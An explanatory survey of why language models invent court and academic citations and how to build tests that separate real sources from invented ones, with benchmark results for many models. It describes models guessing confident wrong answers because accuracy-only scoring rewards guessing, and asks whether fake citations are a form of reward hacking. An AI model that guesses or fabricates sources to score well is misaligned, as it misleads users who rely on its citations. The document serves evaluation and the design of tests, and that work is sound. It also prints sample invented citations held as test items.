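In a hypothetical training set, 100 million reporter citations cover 10 million cases, and 60% of those cases are cited only once. These 6 million singletons are 6% of all the citations, so the singleton rate is 6%. If every case has at least a million plausible wrong citations, the second term is negligible, and the third is about 1.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore give a wrong citation at least 4.5% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper bound, which implies that some calibrated model would be wrong at most about 6.1% of the time.

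The model behind the upper bound memorizes every citation in its training text, including those that appear once, and errs only on cases it never saw. These errors therefore need not fall on the singletons, which matter because they indicate how often unseen cases come up. The training text contains no information about an unseen case, so its citation can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. Whatever labels the classifier has already given to the candidates, it will be wrong about that case half the time on average. Its expected error on unseen cases is therefore half of the missing mass, which the factor of 2 in the inequality doubles to the whole. Real models also fail to retain much of what appears only once or twice in their training text, as the experiments on frequency showed, so their error rates should be higher than this minimum.

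The 4.5% is an average over questions weighted by how often they come up in the training text, where famous cases dominate. Weighting every case equally would include far more unseen ones. The figure is also compatible with a model getting every landmark case right, and it doesn't show whether a model will be right about any particular case. For facts that always recur, such as the capitals of countries, the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound gives no information.

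The bound also doesn't apply to a model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer, because that model is no longer calibrated in the required sense. Kalai and Vempala explicitly warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, although Dahl and colleagues cite them as showing that models must hallucinate at least some of the time, and go on to consider what follows if hallucinations are "here to stay". Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to inevitability, a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. A model that can search can also avoid hallucinating about a case missing from its training text by looking it up.

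### Why scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

They blame the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to keep the methods that encourage guessing. A yes-or-no citation test scored this way would also reward guessing. A model that guessed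 on every item would get about half of them right, while one that abstained on the obscure cases would get no points for them.

They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty should be t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75%, that is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect to lose 0.6 points by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), so it should abstain. A model that is 90% sure can expect to gain 0.6 points, so it should answer.

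Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the scoring argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using four models and 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They compared the models' ordinary answers with those given under a safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

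| Model | Correct, ordinary | Wrong, ordinary | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds, but GPT-5 would rank lower with it on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score, even when the rule had no penalty for errors. For that rule, however, the researchers had changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

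Telling the models about the penalty made them abstain more often, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better saying "I don't know" to every question. Asking a model to confirm a citation "only if certain" therefore can't be relied on to stop it from guessing. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may respond better. The researchers also concede that ordinary users rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so a test that doesn't mention the penalty is closer to normal use.

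### Objections and replies

Kalai and Vempala themselves raise the most important objection, at least for academic references. Authors want people to notice their work, so even an uncited article usually appears on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. Few articles should therefore be singletons, and the bound gives little reason to expect fabricated references, although models were notorious for them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. In the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues likewise suggest that a neural network represents this kind of information poorly, and less reliably than a database of titles built from the same text. That is plausible, but it means the singleton argument explains only part of the problem.

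Court decisions may fit the argument better, because routine district court rulings don't appear on CVs. Several websites may carry copies of a ruling, but developers try to remove duplicates from training text, which could reduce those copies to one. Neither Kalai paper estimates the singleton rate for cases, so the 6% in the example above is only an illustration.

Another objection is that citations are not completely arbitrary, since a model can rule out impossible ones by reasoning. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound assumes that all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true, and they acknowledge that this may not hold for facts that partly follow a pattern. They also prove versions that allow some unseen factoids to be more likely than others, within limits.

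*Innovation* (2026), which derives further lower bounds, states that the original result makes hallucination unavoidable for a calibrated model only if the missing mass exceeds an error term that depends on the ratio of true statements to unseen ones. Citations should meet this condition easily, since so many false combinations of name, volume and page are possible. Without the assumption that unseen statements have equal expected probabilities, the error term is multiplied by the number of training documents, which makes the condition much harder to meet.

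The bound is also hard to test on a real model, because measuring miscalibration requires the true distribution of facts, which researchers usually don't have. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miao and Kearns, reports experiments on the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination. Kalai and colleagues say that this work largely corroborates their account. But when Miao and Kearns tried to turn the bound into an equation for predicting the hallucination rate, the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The singleton rate is therefore more useful for explaining why errors occur than for predicting how many a given model will make.

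Good prediction alone doesn't force a model to hallucinate, either. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the single word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves normally otherwise. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, and its average prediction loss rises by less than 7 bits per document, which is very little for a long text. The model is useless, but the example shows that the proof depends on calibration, which post-training can change. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that it was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

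The argument about scoring has less direct support than the mathematics. The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores penalize a useful safeguard, but it did not involve training any model under a different scoring rule. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them empirically. The paper tries to separate them with questions about obscure and nonexistent sources. If missing knowledge is the main cause, a model needs better memory or a way to search. If incentives matter more, some models may already have usable information about whether a source exists and still give a confident wrong answer.

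## How to build a test that separates real sources from invented ones

A test of whether models can identify real sources must also include invented ones. In their main experiment, Dahl and colleagues asked models whether cases were real but used only real cases, so "yes" was always the correct answer. The models did better on this question than on any other, partly because they tended to say yes about any case. The researchers showed this tendency by also asking about fake cases.

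A tester can avoid this problem, and several less obvious ones, by working in this order:

1. Draw real sources from several bands of prominence, all from before the model's training cutoff.
2. Make the invented sources.
3. Prove that they do not exist.
4. Match the two sets in form.
5. Fix the wording of the question and the allowed answers.
6. Score the real and invented sources separately, then combine the two results.

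### Drawing the real sources

Models are much more accurate about famous sources than obscure ones, so an overall average depends heavily on which sources the tester picked. It is better to group the real sources by prominence and report each group separately. Naboulsi did this with 900 questions, divided equally among law, medicine and a mix of other academic subjects. In each field, 100 questions concern well-known sources, 100 concern obscure ones and 100 have no correct answer. Models have to supply citations in this test, but the same design would work for questions about whether a source exists.

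In law, Naboulsi's well-known sources are Supreme Court decisions with at least 100 citing references and appeals court decisions with at least 50. The obscure ones are district court decisions with 2 to 49. The two groups differ in court level as well as prominence, so a tester who wants to isolate prominence should take both groups from the same court.

Many models call a source fake if it appeared after their training cutoff. In *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test made of academic references, GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41.1% on older papers to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025. Naboulsi allowed only sources from before 2023 but at first failed to apply the rule to some of the legal questions, so 45 opinions from 2023 or later got into the well-known group. Naboulsi replaced them before questioning any model.

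Someone should also look up every real citation exactly as it will appear in the test. Liu and colleagues took their real citations from federal appeals briefs filed before 2022 and assumed they were correct. They later found more than ten typos, including 216 F.3d 659 for 276 F.3d 659 and *Fuentes v. Shervin* for *Fuentes v. Shevin*. A model that flagged one of these citations would have been right, but the original answer key would have counted it as a false alarm.

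### Four ways to make an invented source

| Method | Example | What the model has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| New names with a plausible reporter citation | Two made-up parties, placed in a real volume at a page where no decision starts | No such case exists |
| Altered volume, series or page | 133 S. Ct. 1017 becomes 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | The location is wrong |
| Recombined real parts | *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338, which is the location of *Cinel v. Connick* | The name and location belong to different cases |
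| Citations that models produced | *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 | No such case exists, although it looks typical |

Newly invented case names fit the existence question best, because the cases clearly don't exist. The tester has to choose the names carefully, since odd or very generic parties would stand out from real ones.

Altering a number in a real citation or recombining parts of several produces a mismatched citation, which may well name a real case. If a tester changes only the page number of *Cinel v. Connick* and asks whether it is a real case, "yes" is a reasonable answer. The tester should instead ask whether the whole citation is correct, and keep these results separate from those for wholly invented cases. Separating them can change which checker ranks first, as Kim and colleagues found when they stopped counting real works with wrong details as fabrications.

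Invented citations that recombine parts of real ones are useful because a model can't identify them by familiarity alone. A model that recognizes both *Boone v. Vinson* and 15 F.3d 1338 might accept the combination, even though it could have rejected a name it had never seen. To answer correctly, it has to remember which name goes with which location.

Small alterations to real references show which kinds of error a checker misses. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) usually changed a single field, such as the year or title, so the results would show if a checker caught wrong titles but missed wrong years. But small alterations can also make the labels doubtful. Some of the altered titles in *HALLMARK* differ from the real ones only in a hyphen or in British rather than American spelling, and few people would say that the paper cited in such a reference doesn't exist.

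Citations produced by models are the closest to what a checker will face in practice. Of 72 fabricated references that Kim and colleagues collected from published audits, 40 were entirely invented but realistic, and only 5 had titles that differed from a real one by a word or two. A test made up mostly of slightly altered real references would therefore represent ordinary use poorly. The tester should collect citations from several models, since each may fabricate differently, and must check every citation, because models asked for fictional references sometimes return real ones. Kim and colleagues discarded about 12% of the references they generated with GPT-5.1 for being too similar to real papers.

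Several groups combine methods. *CiteAudit* (2026) contains both fake references found in academic papers and controlled alterations of real ones. Li and colleagues supplement their altered references with 957 fabricated ones from papers that two conferences had rejected for containing them. Every reference in this second set is fabricated, so it can't show how often a model flags real references as fake, and its results mean little unless that rate is measured on other data.

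### Proving that a source does not exist

A failed search does not prove that a source is invented. For *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) collected 17,443 citations from four models and searched for them in two large academic indexes, Crossref and Semantic Scholar. Between 36% and 61% remained unresolved, depending on the model and prompt. After checking 100 citations by hand, the researchers concluded that many of the unresolved ones were fabricated, though not necessarily all.

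Naboulsi used a stricter procedure with two steps. The first was a fuzzy title search, which tolerates up to three inserted, deleted or substituted characters, in Crossref, OpenAlex (an open index of research), PubMed (an index of medical literature) and CourtListener. *Fuentes v. Shervin*, for example, is one deletion away from the real case. Naboulsi rejected a candidate if any index returned even a partial match.

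The second step is to look for real works that closely resemble a candidate but are worded differently. A program called SPECTER converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. Naboulsi compared each candidate with the top five results of a title search and rejected it if its similarity to any of them was 0.85 or higher.

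To calibrate the threshold of 0.85, Naboulsi tried it on 30 pairs of known near-duplicates. It rejected all 30, and the lowest similarity was 0.912. It also rejected 3 of 6 pairs of papers that were related but different. Rejecting too much is the safer mistake here, since the tester only loses some usable candidates.

The calibration sample is so small that even with 30 successes out of 30, the procedure could be missing up to about 10% of near-duplicates. Naboulsi also describes the calibration in terms of papers, and SPECTER was designed for scientific text, so the figures are weaker evidence about case names. The procedure also leaves invented sources that are unusually far from anything in the literature, so a model might reject some of them because their subjects seem odd.

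The tester can check a reported court decision more directly by opening the cited volume and seeing whether the case starts on the cited page. The tester still has to search for the party names, because a case with those names may exist elsewhere. Naboulsi left out state courts because CourtListener's coverage of their unreported decisions is incomplete, so a search could have missed a real case that matched an invented one.

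Mistakes get through even careful filtering. Kim and colleagues later found that 27 supposedly fake references in their 1,119-item development set were real. Some citations remain uncertain after every search. Liu and colleagues gave a few of these an optional label, which gives credit to a model that flags them but does not penalize one that doesn't. Leaving such citations out of the test is simpler.

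### Matching the two sets in form

The altered citation in the table, 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183, comes from Liu and colleagues, who made non-existent citations by changing the volume, reporter or page to an implausible value. The *California Reporter* was still in its third series when lawyers filed the briefs, so "Cal. Rptr. 4th" did not exist. A model can reject this citation if it has learned the reporters' names, even if it has learned nothing about any case.

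This is a shortcut, a way to get the right answer without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Academic tests can have shortcuts too. Some of the fake references in *HALLMARK* credit John Doe and Jane Smith, or have a publication date five years in the future. Kim and colleagues deliberately included these as easy items and report results by difficulty. But about a quarter of the fake references in their development set belong to the easiest group, so an overall detection rate overstates how well a model detects realistic fabrications.

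To remove shortcuts, the tester should give the real and invented citations the same mix of courts, reporters, years and name lengths. Volume and page numbers should fall within the normal range for the reporter and year. DOIs can also be a shortcut, since only 46% of the real references in *HALLMARK* have one. If every invented reference had a DOI, a model could do better than chance by flagging whatever has one. When Kim and colleagues made fake DOIs, they varied the prefixes and endings so that no single pattern would identify them as fake. They also hid the web address field, because a checker could otherwise test the link instead of the reference.

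If a tester invents citations by altering only obscure real cases, a model could do well by accepting every famous name. Liu and colleagues checked for this and found that the altered and unaltered cases in their data had similar citation counts. When they changed a case name, they also changed it everywhere in the brief. Otherwise, a model could have detected the change by noticing that the same case was called *Boone v. Vinson* in one paragraph and *Cinel v. Connick* in the next.

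A simple way to find remaining shortcuts is to train a small classifier on features such as name length, reporter, year and page number. The classifier has no information about individual cases, so if it separates real citations from invented ones better than chance on new items, a language model could use the same shortcuts.

### Fixing the question and the allowed answers

The wording of the prompt can change a model's results a lot. Kim and colleagues tested four models on 150 references, using four versions of their prompt. Changing only the wording moved a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. A comparison between models with the same prompt is therefore more trustworthy than any one model's false alarm rate.

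A tester should therefore write several versions of the question in advance, some asking whether the source is real and others whether it is invented, and publish the results for all of them. Choosing the best version after seeing the results would overstate the model's ability. Variety also matters when a model writes the questions. For *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) had three reviewers check every item derived from 100 of the 1,000 court opinions. The reviewers' main complaint was that the prompts were too similar, rather than that the answers were wrong.

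The allowed answers should be short and fixed, for example "real", "invented" and "cannot tell". Each source needs its own conversation so that earlier answers do not influence later ones. The prompt should not include the proportion of invented sources. Search must be off for a closed-book test.

The tester should also record the test date and the exact model version, because companies can change a service without changing its name. Using the same references both times, Kim and colleagues measured a false alarm rate for Claude Opus 4.7 of 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September.

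### Balanced accuracy and d-prime

Suppose model A flags 5% of real sources and 10% of invented ones. It would score 95% on a test of only real sources, even though it misses 90% of invented ones and its flags are only weak evidence that a source is invented. Model B has the opposite answer bias, flagging 90% of real sources and 95% of invented ones.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
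| False alarm rate | 5% | 90% |
| Detection rate | 10% | 95% |
| Score on real sources only | 95% | 10% |
| Score on invented sources only | 10% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| d-prime | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the score on real sources and the score on invented ones. For model A, that is (95% + 10%) / 2 = 52.5%. Flipping a coin or giving the same answer every time would score 50%. Both models are therefore only slightly better than guessing, even though model A scores very well on real sources and model B on invented ones. Model B is realistic, since Kim and colleagues found that several small open models flagged more than 95% of everything they were given.

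Unlike ordinary accuracy, balanced accuracy does not depend on the share of real sources in the test. If 98% of the sources were real, model A's ordinary accuracy would be 93.3% and model B's would be 11.7%, although the two are equally bad at telling real sources from invented ones.

The other measure, d-prime, comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to notice something from their willingness to report it. Imagine that a model gives every source a suspicion score and flags those above some threshold. The scores for real sources form one bell curve and the scores for invented sources form another. d-prime is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. Answer bias corresponds to the position of the threshold, and moving the threshold does not change d-prime. The formula is

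d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For model A, z(10%) is −1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d-prime is about 0.36. For model B, the calculation is 1.64 − 1.28, which gives the same result. A model that can't tell the two sets apart has a d-prime of 0, while one with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate has a d-prime of about 2.56.

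Balanced accuracy is easier to understand than d-prime, but it still depends somewhat on bias. If model A's threshold were at the midpoint between the curves and its d-prime were still 0.36, it would flag about 43% of real sources and 57% of invented ones. Its balanced accuracy would rise from 52.5% to about 57%. Moving the threshold leaves d-prime unchanged only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, which may not be true for a language model. d-prime is also infinite when the flag rate for one set is 0% or 100%. Testers commonly avoid this by adding half an item to the number of flags and one item to the total in each set.

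Neither measure replaces the two original rates. Models A and B have identical scores, but a court clerk who has to investigate every flag would be much worse off with model B.

In a test with 200 real and 200 invented sources, the five-point gap between model A's two rates would be barely distinguishable from guessing, because the 95% margin of error on the gap is also about five points. With 1,000 of each, the margin falls to about 2.3 points.

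### Scoring abstentions

How a test scores abstentions affects both balanced accuracy and the detection rate. Dahl and colleagues didn't count abstentions as hallucinations, which is reasonable when measuring how often models make false statements. But if a test of source checking used the same rule, a model that always abstained would make no errors despite being useless.

Suppose there are 100 real and 100 invented sources, and a model abstains on half of each. It flags 40 of the other 50 invented sources and 5 of the other 50 real ones as invented. Its balanced accuracy on the sources it judged is 85%. If every abstention counts as "real", its detection rate is 40%, its false alarm rate is 5%, and its balanced accuracy is 67.5%. If every abstention counts as "invented", its detection rate is 90%, its false alarm rate is 55%, and its balanced accuracy is again 67.5%. The last two accuracies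 match because the model abstained equally often on both sets. If it had abstained mostly on invented sources, an abstention would have been evidence that a source was invented.

Kim and colleagues wrote bibtex-updater, a program that looks up references in databases and leaves about 14% of them undecided. Its detection rate is 82.0% if undecided references count as real and 99.2% if they are left out. A published score should therefore come with the share of references that the checker decided.

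The prompt also affects how often models abstain. Chen and colleagues told three open models not to guess if they were uncertain about a citation. Llama 3.1 8B then abstained on 37.3% of questions and Qwen3 14B on 30.1%, but Mistral 7B on only 1.7%. The share of correct citations stayed near zero for all three. These questions asked models to produce citations rather than judge whether sources exist, but the result is a good reason to test with and without permission to abstain.

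Technical failures need their own category. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, errors in the connection to DeepSeek-R1 affected 151 of 448 references, including all 148 fabricated ones. Counting these failures as abstentions would have attributed connection errors to the model.

### When another model marks the answers

If the test has reliable labels and one-word answers, a short program can mark it. When the answers are long, or when researchers need to check whether citations a model produced are real, they often use a second language model as a judge, but the judge adds errors of its own.

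Naboulsi used a model with web search to judge citations. In a check of 50 citations, the complete procedure agreed with Naboulsi's own labels 96% of the time. But 88% of those citations were real, so a judge that always said "real" would have scored 88%, and the difference of four citations could have been chance. A second check used 150 citations, with more fabrications among them. The procedure beat the always-"real" strategy, but it detected only 78.1% of the fabrications, and only 78.1% of the citations it called fabricated were in fact fabricated. One person provided all the human labels, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

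The judge also changed during the work. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and about 49% of the remaining 15,480, although the mix of citations was nearly the same. A tester who judged one model's answers early and another's late could have mistaken this change for a difference between the models. Judging the answers in random order would prevent that, and rejudging the same sample at intervals would reveal the change.

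Even a simple matching rule needs checking. Chen and colleagues told their judge, GPT-4o-mini, to accept a citation if it contained the correct one or was contained in it. The rule sensibly accepts "466 U.S. 668" for *Strickland v. Washington*, 466 U.S. 668. Taken literally, the rule also accepts "66 U.S. 668", which is in a different volume.

### Keeping the test out of training data

The real sources in a closed-book test should come from the period that the training text covers, but the invented sources and the answer key should not be in that text. Once a list of invented cases is online, a later model may be trained on it. The model might then accept the cases because their names are familiar, or reject them because it has memorized the list. *Varghese* is already useless as a test item because a model may well call it fake after being trained on text about Mata's lawyers. Fabrications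 from other court filings have the same problem if court orders or public databases name them.

Naboulsi released only two sets of 50 questions and held back the rest. Models often repeat the question in their answers, so Naboulsi also masked long passages in the published answers that matched the unreleased questions. Kim and colleagues put canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters, into their data. A model that reproduces one was almost certainly trained on the data. None of the models they tested did, but this is weaker evidence that the models weren't trained on it, because a model can learn from a page without being able to reproduce it.

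Keeping a test set private isn't enough if it resembles the public one. In the hidden part of *HALLMARK*, 109 of the 244 fake references are altered citations of papers that the public part cites correctly. A model trained on the public part could compare these fakes with the correct versions from memory. A private test should use different real sources and newly invented ones, and the tester should replace them once they become public.

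## Asking a model directly whether a source exists

The simplest way to check a citation with a language model is to ask it whether the source is real. It is hard to find out how well models can answer this from memory, because many tests of "citation verification" measure something other than whether a source exists, and some give the model the source's text. The most direct test in law dates from the GPT-4 era. In a test on references from real academic papers, a 2026 model working without search missed about three quarters of the faulty ones.

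### Real and invented court cases

Dahl and colleagues gave each model a case's name, reporter citation and year, asked whether it was a real case, and told it to answer only "yes" or "no". They used this prompt first on their 5,000 real cases per court level, then on invented cases. Each invented case had plausible party names and a citation to the right reporter for its court, as in the appeals court case *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, 656 F.3d 262. Judging from the published standard errors, there were about 1,000 invented cases per level.

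| Model | Supreme Court: real cases denied | Supreme Court: invented cases accepted | Appeals courts: real cases denied | Appeals courts: invented cases accepted | District courts: real cases denied | District courts: invented cases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.4% | 0.0% | 23.7% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4% | 66.1% | 0.3% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 96.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 5.4% | 17.1% | 2.5% | 67.4% | 1.6% | 70.6% |
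| Llama 2 | 30.3% | 0.0% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were far too likely to classify a case as real. GPT-3.5 misclassified only one in a thousand real district court cases as nonexistent, but it also classified 97% of the invented ones as real. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. PaLM 2's balanced accuracy was 89% for Supreme Court cases but only about 65% for lower court cases.

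The figures in the table don't support Dahl and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 and Llama 2 had the opposite bias and "simply prefer to deny the existence of any case". Both models accepted between 70% and 84% of the real cases and rejected at least 93% of the invented ones. Their balanced accuracy was between 85% and 92%, which is good for models from 2023.

This result may be too good to reflect memory of the cases. On the other questions in the study, the models generally did best on Supreme Court cases, which are the most prominent. But Llama 2 wrongly labeled more real cases as nonexistent from the Supreme Court than from either of the lower levels, and GPT-4 did so slightly more for the Supreme Court than for the district courts. Llama 2's other answers also showed very little memory of these cases. When given a case's name and asked for the reporter citation, it was wrong 94% of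 the time for Supreme Court cases and almost always for lower-court cases.

Recognizing a name is easier than recalling a citation, so Llama 2 could still have recognized some of the real cases. It could also have separated many real names from invented ones by style, without having learned anything about the cases. The real Supreme Court cases go back to 1794 and include names like *Gunther v. Liverpool and London and Globe Insurance Company*, while *SolarFlare Technologies* sounds like a company in a law school exercise. Judging by style would be little help with a fabrication like *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which sounds like a real case.

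The researchers also tried a longer prompt that began with three answered examples: *Brown v. Board of Education* (yes), *Bowers v. Hardwick* (yes) and the invented *Columbia University v. Rodham* (no). With this prompt, Llama 2 answered "no" for virtually all 15,000 real cases. It may just have been repeating the answer to the last example. Dahl and colleagues mostly discuss the longer prompt, which may be why they describe Llama 2 as denying everything.

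GPT-4 moved in the other direction. With the examples, it denied 18% of real Supreme Court cases, 13% of appeals court cases and 5% of district court cases. The researchers did not test the longer prompt on invented cases, so the examples may have made GPT-4 more accurate or just more likely to say "yes".

### High verification scores in LegalCiteBench

LegalCiteBench, which Chen and colleagues released in May 2026, has 23,646 items based on real American court opinions. The researchers tested 21 models on it without search. The models scored extremely low when they had to supply citations and much higher when they had to check them.

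In two of the tasks, the model has to supply citations. In one, it is given a lawyer's description of a legal problem, based on a real opinion, and has to list the cases that the court cited. In the other, it is given two to four of those citations and has to supply the rest. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored only 6.80 out of 100 on the first task and 6.35 on the second.

The answer key contains only the cases that one court cited, often more than a dozen, so a real and relevant case outside that list counts as an error. These scores therefore don't mean that 93% of the models' citations were fabricated. Even a good lawyer working from memory would score badly. The results show that models can't reconstruct a court's list of authorities, which is much harder than recognizing whether one named case exists.

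Scores on the two checking tasks ranged from 41 to 96. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that models verify citations better than they produce them, but neither task includes an invented case.

In the first of these tasks, error detection, the model reads a paragraph of legal analysis containing one citation and decides whether the citation is correct. The researchers apparently altered the volume, page or reporter series in half of the versions. One paragraph cites *Commonwealth v. Smith*, a real case, at 972 S.W.2d 485, when the correct volume is 973.

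Each item in the second task, case verification, describes what a real case established and then asks whether a lawyer can cite a particular case for that principle. For the wrong versions, the researchers replaced the cited case with another real one, chosen at random. In their example, the paragraph describes the Utah Supreme Court's decision in *Estate of Womack* and then asks about citing *Clayton v. University of Kansas Hospital Authority*. A reader who has never heard of either case can see that the names don't match and copy the right one from the paragraph.

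In both tasks, a model can score well above zero by giving the same verdict every time, because wrong verdicts also earn points. A model gets five points for confirming a good citation and two for rejecting one. For a bad citation, it gets five points for rejecting it and giving the right correction, two for rejecting it without the right correction, and one for accepting it. The first three rows below are calculated from these rules, assuming equal numbers of good and bad citations, and the others are published scores.

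| Strategy or model | Error detection | Case verification |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every citation | 60 | 60 |
| Reject every citation, without a right correction | 40 | 40 |
| Reject every citation and name the case in the paragraph | – | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.87 | 70.37 |
| SaulLM-54B | 75.59 | 82.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 58.11 | 90.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.40 | 96.07 |

On error detection, 20 of the 21 models scored lower than a program that accepts every citation would. The exception was SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal text, which scored 75.59. Perfect detection with no right corrections would earn 70 points, so this score suggests that SaulLM restored at least some citations from memory. Sixteen of the other models scored below 50, close to the score for always claiming an error and never fixing it.

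Mistral-7B, a small model, could beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by almost 26 points because of case verification, which mostly tests whether a model can detect that two names in a short text differ. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored over 90 on case verification but 0.06 when it had to list a court's citations.

The published scores don't show why Claude did worse. Its score of 70.37 is almost exactly what a model would get by rejecting every citation and naming the case in the paragraph, but other mixtures of answers would give the same result. Caution could also have lowered its score. A model would lose three of the five points for objecting to a correct citation it couldn't verify, even though a lawyer might prefer that answer.

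In a fifth task, the model reads an anonymized description of a case and must identify it. GPT-5-mini scored 74 on this task but less than 2 on both citation tasks. A model may be able to recall what happened in a case but not where to find it. However, the marking was generous, giving two points out of five for naming the wrong case and three for a related one, and even the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.

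### When the model can read the opinion

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt included the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation had no pinpoint page, so the model only had to decide whether that text supported the claim. When Verma replaced a citation with one to an unrelated case, the models caught between 93% and 100% of the substitutions.

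The result therefore measures how well the model reads the text it is given. A model can easily tell that a paragraph about a mistrial doesn't match a supplied opinion about a pension, even if it has never seen either case before. The test cannot include fabricated cases, because they have no opinions to supply.

Looking up a reporter citation can turn up the wrong case, as happens with *Varghese*. A model that reads the text there will probably detect that it has nothing to do with the claim.

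Detection fell to between 74% and 93% when the substitute was a related case from elsewhere in the same court opinion. When Verma kept the right case and changed only the page, models caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs. They often accepted a wrong page because it was on the right topic.

Models probably couldn't have caught every wrong page, since a different page of the same opinion may support the claim equally well. Three legal analysts who checked a small sample of the test items agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some models also achieved high detection rates by raising many false alarms. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions, 60.6%, but also rejected 34.9% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% and rejected 4.1%.

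Verma also tried a prompt that told the models to check for support on the cited page itself. This increased detection of wrong pages by 10 to 28 percentage points in court opinions, and by 7 to 36 points in briefs, but it also increased false alarms.

### Academic references

The best recent closed-book results are for academic references. In *CITEANCHOR*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) asked two models to judge, without search, 3,356 references from the real-world part of the CiteAudit benchmark, 467 of them faulty. They also list results that CiteAudit's creators had published for three other models, and describe these as direct prompting. The rates and measures below are calculated from their counts.

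| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 80% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% | 74% | 1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% | 65% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26% | 2% | 62% | 1.43 |
| OpenResearcher-30B-A3B | 21% | 17% | 52% | 0.15 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest of these models, flagged 120 of the 467 faulty references and 54 of the 2,889 good ones. Its accuracy was 88%, compared with 86% for accepting every reference. Without web access, OpenResearcher, an open model trained for web research, performed close to chance.

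The d-prime column suggests that GPT-5.6 Luna's low detection rate is partly due to answer bias. The model separated good references from faulty ones better than GPT-5.2 did and about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it rarely called a reference faulty. Small differences between rows mean little, because the prompts may have differed between the two groups of results, and wording alone can shift a model's false alarm rate a lot.

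For someone checking a reference list, GPT-5.6 Luna's flags would be much more useful than its approvals. If 10 of 100 references were faulty, the model would flag about four at the rates in the table, and two or three of those would be faulty. It would approve the other 96, including seven or eight faulty ones, so approval would reduce the chance that a reference is faulty only from 10% to about 8%.

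Tong and colleagues examined 423 of the faulty references in this test. Of these, 252 referred to an identifiable real work but had some details wrong, usually the authors. The researchers could not establish a unique source for the other 171. The detection rates cover both groups, so they don't measure how well a model recognizes a work that doesn't exist.

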